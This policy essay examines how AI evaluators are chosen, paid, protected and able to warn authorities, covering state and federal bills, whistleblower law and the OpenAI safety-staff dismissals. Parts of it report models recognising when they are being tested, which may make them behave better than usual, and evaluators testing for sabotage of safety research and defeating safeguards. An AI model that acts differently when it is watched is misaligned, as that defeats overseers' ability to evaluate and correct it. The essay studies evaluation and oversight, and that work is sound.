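AI developers could adopt similar rules without waiting for a law. When an evaluator's work ended, the developer would announce who ended it and list any disputes over access, scope or redactions. The evaluator would then publish a reply. Researchers could use these statements to count how often evaluators lose access after an adverse finding, which nobody can do now. The rules would have to cover contracts that expire, because AI evaluations are often short projects and a developer can drop an evaluator by not inviting it back.

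### Warnings under AI law

AI laws mostly require the developer, not the auditor, to warn the authorities. METR (2026) notes that developers have 15 days to report a safety incident under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Illinois will also give them 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These duties don't help much if the developer denies that a serious incident has happened. Illinois requires the auditor to follow the developer's confidentiality rules, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so an auditor that disagreed with the developer could take a legal risk by reporting the incident to the state.

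The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), like the New York Assembly's July bill, would let the state read an auditor's full report on request. But it would not require the auditor to warn officials, so they would have to know when to ask for the report.

The closest AI equivalent of Section 10A seems to be in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. MLex (2026) reported in September that it had not advanced. The bill would require the largest developers to retain an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department.

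| | Section 10A | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the warning | The SEC | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What triggers it | A material illegal act that the company has not dealt with | Inadequate protection against catastrophe that poses an imminent risk |
| Deadline | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | 72 hours at most |
| Auditor's protection | No private lawsuits over what its report to the SEC contains | No lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

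The authority that receives the warning needs experts who can understand it, a secure way to store it and the power to act on it. The bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. But a government may be slow to demand a repair if its own agencies rely on the model or want to exploit the flaw themselves.

Section 10A covers only illegal acts, but a dangerous AI model may break no law, so an AI rule has to define the danger itself. The bill uses the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that defeated a model's network safeguards in 46 of 50 attempts would have to decide whether an attack on that scale was imminent, and might well conclude that it wasn't.

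Under the bill's second route for such findings, auditors would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer would have no formal chance to edit the reports first. Auditors would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable conclusion. This route matters because a very high threshold would produce almost no warnings. If Section 10A covers about 5,000 companies, five reports a year is one for every thousand companies. At that rate, the six developers that signed the White House accord would together take more than 160 years, on average, to produce one report. AI developers may run into serious trouble far more often than ordinary companies, but probably not often enough to make such a rare warning useful.

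The bill's 72-hour deadline starts when the auditor determines that a risk is imminent. An auditor reluctant to send the warning could therefore put off that decision and keep testing for another month. It would be safer to start the 72 hours when the auditor first tells the developer in writing that it suspects such a risk.

**Protection from contract claims.** Suppose an auditor warns the Secretary, who suspends a model for two weeks, and the alarm turns out to be false. The developer might sue the auditor for breaching confidentiality. The bill's immunity covers losses from a catastrophe and does not mention contract claims, so it might not help when no catastrophe has happened. A court could well refuse to punish an auditor for a warning the law required, but a small organisation would not want to be the test case. Section 10A protects auditors better in this situation because its immunity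 covers the report's contents, even if they are wrong.

The bill does give auditors a strong reason to report failures. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. In the earlier example, this would greatly raise L, the auditor's loss if someone exposes its silence.

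Developers could let auditors warn an authority by adding one sentence to their contracts, without any new law. The terms that METR and Apollo Research have disclosed mainly concern publication, and it is unclear whether either could take an urgent finding to a government without the developer's consent.

### Declining to give an opinion

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence may issue a "disclaimer of opinion", explaining that they have reached no conclusion and why. Apollo did something similar in early 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that Apollo's testing "did not yield conclusive results" and printed a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed.

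Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January and a second version two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would take significant time to design, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. It also said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

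*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried this as a "procedural footnote" when it should have been a "flashing alarm". The first criticism is a little unfair, since the summary has its own headed section, although it is on page 119. The second is more persuasive, because if a leading evaluator could not test the model properly in the time it had, readers should also put less trust in other tests that the model might have recognised.

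The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 but still reported results. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research in three working days of testing. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, but it was right 80% of the time when asked which of two conversations was a test. The institute warned that this awareness complicated its results. Reporting weak evidence with a warning and declining to draw a conclusion are both honest, and readers of the system card could compare the two approaches.

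Apollo's explanation makes its refusal much less suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models have a serious hidden problem. Evaluators decline to assess 8 of the 80 sound models, for ordinary reasons such as lack of time, and 8 of the 20 bad ones, because some evaluators would rather decline than publish bad news. A reader who hears only that an evaluator declined should raise the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 50%. If the evaluator gives a believable reason that would apply equally to sound and bad models, the chance stays at 20%, whereas a favorable assessment would have lowered it.

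The reason also shows who could fix the problem. Researchers need better tests if the model recognises the current ones, and customers can ask a developer why it refused to hand over records. Apollo's explanation leaves out how much longer it would have needed and whether it asked Anthropic to wait, so readers can't tell how much the release schedule contributed to the problem.

Readers can draw these inferences only if they know that an evaluator started work, which is another reason to register audits in advance.

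## Legal protection for auditors and for staff who talk to them

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give auditing firms some legal protection, but firms learn about many problems from individuals, who can lose their jobs for speaking up. Suppose three people know about the faulty network safeguards. An engineer at the developer tells the visiting evaluators that managers knew about the flaw before release. A tester at the evaluation firm watches her manager delete "46 of 50 attempts" from the report. A graduate student with an ordinary customer account finds the flaw and wants to publish it.

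The developer can fire the engineer. The tester's own firm can fire her, and the developer can sue her or ask the firm to take her off the project. The developer can close the student's account or sue him, even though it doesn't employ him. Laws against retaliation usually specify whom they protect, what those people may report and whom they may tell, so a law that protects the engineer can easily leave out the tester and the student.

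### What the laws cover

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A developer's employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | A lawsuit, with injunctions and legal fees |
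| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
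| EU Whistleblower Directive (in force) | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff and volunteers | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | The company's reporting channel, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Compensation under national law, and the employer must prove that a dismissal had another cause |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, in force) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs |

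SB 53 protects few people. An engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague skipped the safety tests may not be covered, because assessing risk isn't his job. California's general whistleblower law would cover him, but only if he reported a breach of law. An early version of SB 53 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed them. The act protects covered employees who report that the developer broke the act, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risk. It also protects their warnings about danger, but only if the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object to this limit in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, though they describe it as applying to safety disclosures in general.

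The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would cover more people and much smaller dangers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but the unofficial tracker congress.wiki recorded no progress over the following months. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups to the committee that has to consider the bill. In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so neither version was law.

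The bill's main advance is its reference to danger. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal, and most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. But the bill protects a report about danger only if someone failed "to appropriately respond" to it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete that condition, arguing that it makes the whistleblower prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and lets an employer cite any response in its defense, even a cosmetic one. The developer of the faulty safeguards could block only the exact wording the evaluators had used, leave every other version of the attack working, and argue that it had responded.

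Double back pay also leaves out much of what staff at an AI company can lose, because they often hold shares worth far more than their salaries. Sayidali and colleagues recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Under the bill, a researcher on $300,000 a year who won her case after a year would get $600,000 in back pay, but she might still lose her unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly.

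### The engineer's conversation with the auditor

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists auditors among the people an employee may tell. An employee would therefore be safer going to the attorney general than answering an evaluator's questions, even though the developer invited the evaluator in to ask them.

The federal bill protects reports to "another individual working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, and a lawyer could argue that this covers some auditors. Accenture's staff might qualify at Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for their work. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so its staff are harder to describe as working for the company. On that reading, employees would take a bigger legal risk by talking to METR than to Accenture, even though METR has less financial reason to keep quiet.

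The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, and its preamble mentions auditors as a possible choice. If a developer gave its embedded evaluator that role, an employee in the EU who reported a breach of the AI Act to the evaluator would have the same protection as one who reported it to the company's compliance office. The directive takes effect through EU countries' national laws, though, so it does little for people who work in San Francisco.

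British company law gives financial auditors the right to demand information and explanations from a company's employees, and makes it a crime to knowingly mislead them. Employees who answer are therefore doing what the law requires, which makes it awkward for the company to punish them. An AI law could give AI auditors the same right, limited to questions within the audit's scope.

### The tester and *Lawson v. FMR*

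The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. The tester's firm fits that definition, so the bill would bar it from firing her for telling a regulator that the developer had ignored a serious danger. The developer doesn't pay her, so the bill would not stop it from suing her for breach of confidence or pressing her firm to remove her. To be protected, she would also have to report the danger itself, because a manager who softens a report may not be breaking any federal law.

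Gitau and colleagues consider this one of the bill's main gaps. An evaluator's researchers may see that a developer reported only its better results, or designed a test that was bound to understate a model's capabilities. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system or to safety information under a written agreement. They would also forbid retaliation by any organisation that can influence that person's work under a contract, whether or not it pays. That would protect the tester from the developer as well as from her firm. Sayidali and colleagues write that the June amendment extends protection to contractors. The original bill already covers independent contractors, so the amendment helps the tester only if it covers contractors' employees.

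American courts have dealt with a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed Enron's collapse. It forbids a listed company or its contractors to punish "an employee" for reporting suspected fraud, but doesn't specify whose employee. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators' complaint that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

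In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court settled whether the act protects contractors' employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds had to file reports with the SEC, like listed companies, but had no employees of their own. Lawson said her employer retaliated after she questioned accounting that overstated the cost of running the funds. Zang said his employer fired him for pointing out errors in a draft filing. The employers argued that the act protected only the funds' own employees.

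The Court ruled six to three that the act also protects employees of a public company's contractors. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people at Enron's outside firms, including its auditor Arthur Andersen, had faced retaliation from their own employers when they tried to expose misconduct. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought this reading had no sensible limit. The act also binds a public company's individual employees, so she argued that the majority's reading would let a babysitter sue a parent who worked at Walmart if the parent stopped hiring him after he reported an internet fraud by the parent's teenage son.

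After *Lawson*, the tester has some protection if a listed developer has hired her firm. If the developer tells investors that its safeguards work and she reports that claim to the SEC as fraud, her firm can't lawfully fire her for reporting it. But the act covers only fraud and breaches of SEC rules. If the developer has told investors nothing about the safeguards, a report that the product is dangerous probably wouldn't be a report of fraud. The ruling also mainly protects her from her own firm, so the developer might still get her removed from the project.

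The tester would be better protected in Europe. The EU directive covers information about any organisation that a person deals with through work, so she could report the developer even though she has never worked for it. She would also not be liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

### The OpenAI dismissals

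On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

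OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that on 9 October, after the three had published a letter in their defence, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

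The three give different accounts of OpenAI's reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning easy to monitor, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

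In the letter, all three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news outlet The Information. They also deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited how they handled information, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed what Korbak and Balesni say it told them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. That may be right about Korbak, but it doesn't fit Wang's own account. Koch also helps whistleblowers for a living. On the public evidence, Korbak may have sent METR something he had no permission to share, or OpenAI may have punished him for being too helpful.

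If Korbak's account is correct and he worked in California, SB 53 would probably cover him because his work involved investigating a serious safety incident, but it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. The state's general whistleblower law protects reports even when making them is part of an employee's job, but it doesn't list private auditors as recipients either. It's unclear whether the federal bill would have helped him even if Congress had passed it. The law therefore gives little protection to an employee whom a developer assigns to talk to its auditor.

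The three people OpenAI dismissed might have a better claim if they had also warned managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. If they could show that such a warning contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Whether they could show this depends on what they told managers and when.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. METR published its Hugging Face investigation on 26 August, 36 days before news of the dismissals. But the presumption would apply to Korbak's dealings with METR only if the law protected conversations with auditors.

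The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of its embedded assessors in November. But OpenAI's rule about unapproved employees who contact Apollo lets the company know which of them want to talk to the auditor, even if it also protects staff from accidentally breaking a policy.

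The dismissals could make auditing harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees have seen the company remove an auditor's main contact without a public explanation, so a cautious engineer may answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. A developer could reduce this fear by giving each contact a written list of what they may share, logging what they send, and asking someone outside the contact's chain of command to review any alleged breach before disciplinary action. The developer could also use the log to prove a real violation.

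### Researchers without a contract

None of the four laws in the table was written for the graduate student. The developer doesn't employ him, and he found the flaw in a public product in his own time. Under the EU directive, a university researcher who tested the model as part of her job might argue that she learned of the problem through work, but a hobbyist could not.

The student's legal position in the United States is unclear. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a developer from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a model is biased or gives dangerous advice. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the policy specialist Harley Geiger made a similar point about the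 law in general and called for legislators to explicitly protect research on bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs. He also said that real examples of research stopped by legal fears would help the case, which suggests that advocates did not have many.

Losing an account is a more immediate risk. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced frames from films. The student could easily lose his account by accident. If software flags him as an attacker after his twentieth attempt, he won't find out that the attack works 46 times in 50 or be able to check whether a later repair works.

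In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. To stop ordinary abusers from claiming to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

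Legal protection for auditors depends most on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection for security research in 2024, but that Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to judge a tester's good faith. A developer with that right can deny protection to a tester whose findings it dislikes. OpenAI extended its terms to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Cohere allowed deliberate stress-testing of its models, though without explicitly promising not to sue. Developers can rewrite these company policies, so researchers should save a copy of the terms before starting.

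Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know whom to tell about a flaw. At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software security has settled rules about whom to notify and when, whereas in AI he mostly wrote a paper and posted it online. He said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products. The developer can repair the model, but those companies may need to protect their own customers first.

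*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting which system a flaw affects, how to reproduce it and what harm it could cause. Developers would run reporting programmes that accept more than security bugs and include a safe harbour. A shared centre would pass reports to everyone affected, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. The student would then file one report instead of six, and an organisation other than the developer would hold a dated record of it. If the developer did nothing about the flaw for a year, the student could use that record to prove when the developer had learned of it.

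A reporting system can still keep a finding from the public. Some programmes that pay for reports require researchers to keep them confidential, and a student who accepts $5,000 on those terms may have given up the right to publish. A safe harbour therefore needs a publication date, such as 90 days after the report, that the developer can extend only while it is working on a repair.

### The case for limits

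Developers have reason to fear that broad protection would make leaks harder to stop. An employee could pass a valuable training method to a friend at an evaluation firm and call it a safety disclosure. Someone did give The Information an account of the concerns about Astra. Congress compromised on trade secrets in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives people immunity for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers the engineer, the tester and the student. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or auditors, or disclosures about dangers that break no law.

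Legislators could extend that compromise to auditors who are bound to keep secrets. An employee would be free to answer questions within the audit's scope and to volunteer evidence of danger, but not to hand over unrelated material. The developer could sue an auditor who leaked a secret. This would have protected Korbak if he told METR about the agents' behaviour, but not if he sent it unrelated research.

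Whistleblowers can also be wrong. The tester who saw her manager delete "46 of 50 attempts" may not know that 30 of those attempts used an outdated version of the safeguards. Most of these laws would still protect her if her belief was reasonable. That is sensible, because otherwise she would have to investigate the matter herself before she could safely report it. A mistaken report to a regulator also does limited harm if the regulator keeps it confidential, while a mistaken public accusation can ruin her manager's reputation and drive away the developer's customers.

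The EU directive reflects this difference. People can go straight to an authority, but they can normally go public only if the authority hasn't acted within three months, the danger is imminent or manifest, or reporting to the authority would be futile or bring retaliation. Countries must also penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. Gitau and colleagues want a similar route to the public in the American bill, which currently has none. Three months is too long to wait when a released model is helping people attack power grids, so the exception for imminent danger would matter more in AI than in most industries.

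Security is the best argument for limiting the student's rights, because his tests look just like an attack and a criminal could apply for the same safe harbour. Reasonable conditions would require him to stay out of other people's data and, as with any unpatched flaw, to withhold the method until the developer has had time to fix the problem. The developer could give vetted researchers separate accounts that record every test, so it wouldn't need to ban them for behaving like attackers.

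## Taking the choice and payment of auditors away from developers

Disclosure rules, duties to publish and whistleblower laws all leave the developer choosing and paying its auditor, an arrangement called client-pays. Some critics think these remedies don't address the cause of withheld findings, because the auditor still wants the developer to hire it again. They would end client-pays and have someone else choose and pay the auditor.

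### Independent verification organisations

Most of the recent American proposals would still have developers pay their auditors, but the state would license those auditors. The state would set the safety outcomes it wants, and the licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, would check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Fathom, a non-profit that takes money from philanthropists but not from companies, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

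Supporters argue that officials understand the models less than developers do and that fixed rules soon become outdated, while competing verifiers can keep improving their tests. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the proposed FRONTIER Act for this flexibility.

Developers would usually be the organisations' customers, although Fathom describes the organisations as "fully independent from industry". Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own organisation, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). California's new law doesn't require developers to use one. It lets an organisation charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but bans fees that depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

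### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot, running from October 2027 to March 2031, in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations. Each applicant lists the harms it will check for, proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it, and submits its own policy on conflicts of interest. An applicant could therefore propose a lenient standard to attract future customers, though the department can reject it.

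The act doesn't specify who selects or pays the organisation. Since Fathom describes verification as voluntary for companies, a developer will presumably pick one of the five and pay it. A developer that fails with one could try another, and the act doesn't expressly require the developer to disclose the first attempt publicly. Officials might notice, because the organisations have to share data with the department.

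The developer can presumably decline to rehire a verifier. The state can also revoke the verifier's approval, for example if its checks are misleading, if it isn't independent, or if a serious flaw in its methods let a verified model cause the kind of harm the checks were supposed to prevent. This gives the verifier something to lose, but in the last case the state can act only after someone has been hurt.

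A developer that takes part gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it over an injury or property damage, it can show the court its verification, as long as the lawsuit concerns a risk the verification covered. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

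Suppose a verifier tells the developer in the earlier example to fix its network safeguards, and the developer doesn't. If an attacker then uses the model to wreck a factory, the developer can't rely on its verification in court. This gives developers a good reason to act on adverse findings, but also a reason to persuade the verifier to call the flaw an "observation" instead of a required correction. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

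### The case for insurers as verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the main case against these schemes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that AI Frontiers first published and LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, reposted. His argument has five premises:

1. A verifier that needs repeat business from developers gains by being lenient.
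2. Developers can shop around, so competition rewards the most lenient verifiers, as it did with credit rating agencies before 2008.
3. The government can't easily stop this by revoking licences. It would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and if it had that, it would have little reason to outsource the work.
4. Customers won't demand enough rigour, because much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never chose to use it.
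5. A verifier that has to pay for the harm it failed to foresee will try to assess the risk accurately.

Weil concludes that the law should make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying.

Weil uses the fourth premise to answer people who cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and charges their manufacturers. He thinks that arrangement works because the person who buys a lamp is usually the person it might electrocute, so buyers insist on honest tests. He adds that the laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Car insurers similarly fund an American institute that rates vehicle safety.

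The third premise seems the weakest. Officials don't need to repeat every audit to keep verifiers honest. In the Gujarat experiment, staff repeated only a fifth of the readings. One competent public team could check a random sample of audits, even if it could never do them all.

In his essay, Weil also criticizes an earlier version of California's SB 813, which would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits. He thought this would encourage them to do no more than was required to earn it. He wrote in July that the bill had failed, but in September the governor signed a version that treats an audit as relevant evidence rather than as protection from lawsuits. His objection to developers paying their own auditors still applies to the signed version.

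Under Weil's alternative, the government would set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, which would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The insurer would reassess the policy if the developer started a new frontier training run or decided to let anyone download a model.

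Suppose, with invented numbers, that the faulty network safeguards create a 5% chance each year of $200 million in damage. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year in claims. If it believed a flattering report and charged only $4 million a year, it would lose an average of $6 million a year, while an auditor that wrote the same report for the developer would usually lose nothing.

Compulsory insurance would also make auditors less dependent on developers' goodwill for access. A developer that refused to show its records might find cover very expensive or impossible to get, so it would need the insurer's approval as much as the insurer needed access.

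An insurer has little reason to publish what it finds. It can demand a repair or raise the premium privately, and a public report might help people sue its client. Weil's scheme therefore still needs a disclosure rule, which would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

Insurance also works poorly for the worst risks, as Weil accepts. Suppose a catastrophe costing $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The average loss to society is $100 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion in capital can lose at most $2 billion, so its average loss is only $200,000 a year, and it has hardly any reason to look for the danger. Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and keeping public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect.

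Insurers may also assess AI badly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still never developed the verification methods insurers would need to control risk instead of just pricing it. Those clients are mainly businesses that use AI, though, and an insurer could inspect a handful of developers much more closely. Still, the developer would choose its insurer, and the cheapest offer may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Losses would eventually lead that insurer to correct its estimate, but if serious claims are rare, this could take many years.

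### Who chooses, who pays and who grants access

Other proposals give control of the auditor to a fund, a regulator or the government itself. The table compares them with the client-pays model and Weil's scheme.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
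| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, or the accreditor by striking it off | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund | The developer |
| Assignment | A regulator, or chance | Depends on the scheme | The regulator | The developer, unless a law compels it |
| Levy | Depends on the scheme | Developers, by law | Depends on the scheme | The developer, unless a law compels it |
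| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | The developer, unless a law compels it |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, from premiums | The insurer | The developer, which needs cover |

In a 2025 plan published by Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggest that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American listed company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the auditors, and rotate them after a set period.

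If developers no longer chose and paid their auditors, they couldn't punish one by hiring someone else. But auditors paid by a fund would still depend on developers for access, because the fund can't supply unreleased models or internal records. In the Hugging Face investigation, a fund could have paid for METR and Redwood's use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would still have had to let them into its offices and hand over the transcripts. An evaluator that hopes to be invited in after the next incident has the same reason to be tactful, no matter who pays its staff.

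Koivula and Tlaie recognise that auditors need access as well as money. They want a protected channel for auditors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Sanctions would be easier to impose if the fund's terms made it a breach for a company to refuse to admit the fund's chosen auditor, and required every refusal to be published.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and match them with audits, using fees from companies that opt in. A developer could leave if it disliked the results, so its departure should at least be public. Choosing qualified auditors by lot would go further, because neither developers nor auditors could influence the selection by lobbying. Developers would need a right to object to real conflicts of interest, such as an auditor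 whose main investor is a rival. But if a developer could reject auditors without giving a reason, it could keep out anyone who had criticised it.

A voluntary fund can shrink when its contributors are unhappy, but developers would have to keep paying a legal levy. American listed companies already pay compulsory fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But a levy only determines who pays. If each developer could still choose the auditor its share pays for, that auditor would still have to please the developer.

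Government testing removes the fee developers pay auditors but does not, by itself, remove the need for the developer's consent. American nuclear regulation addresses both payment and consent. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators comes from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the federal regulator, which recovers most of its costs through industry fees. Its rules require each plant to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and the regulator moves them to another site after several years. Embedded evaluators at AI companies also have office space, and some have similar access, but only under a contract that the company can decline to renew.

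An accreditor decides who is fit to audit but normally lets the client choose among those who pass. Desai, whose company Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, and independent review of audit quality. These rules would exclude the least competent auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient of the rest. However, auditors who could lose their accreditation have more to fear from being caught withholding findings, and they are more likely to be caught if the accreditor inspects their working papers.

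California will apply this approach through a register of AI auditors, which it must create by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The bill bars auditors from negotiating a job with a company while taking part in its audit, according to the summary on CalMatters. It also forbids an auditing firm to retaliate against its staff for certain kinds of whistleblowing, which could help the tester who saw her manager delete "46 of 50 attempts". An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register.

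### What could go wrong

A lottery needs several qualified auditors for each audit, and frontier AI has few. If only three organisations can properly test a model's ability to help build biological weapons, and one shares an investor with the developer while another is busy, only one is left to choose. Desai also points out that people who understand models and people who know how to check a company's controls have different skills, and neither group can automatically assess everything. An assigning body could draw one team of each kind, which would widen the pool a little but cost more.

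Public bodies also move slowly. The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to engage an auditor. Connecticut's pilot doesn't start until October 2027, and California has until January 2028 to set its rules for verification organisations. Even with a system in place, an ordinary public tender could take longer than the few days that outside testers sometimes get with a new model. The assigning body would need standing contracts with a panel of auditors to send one within a day or two.

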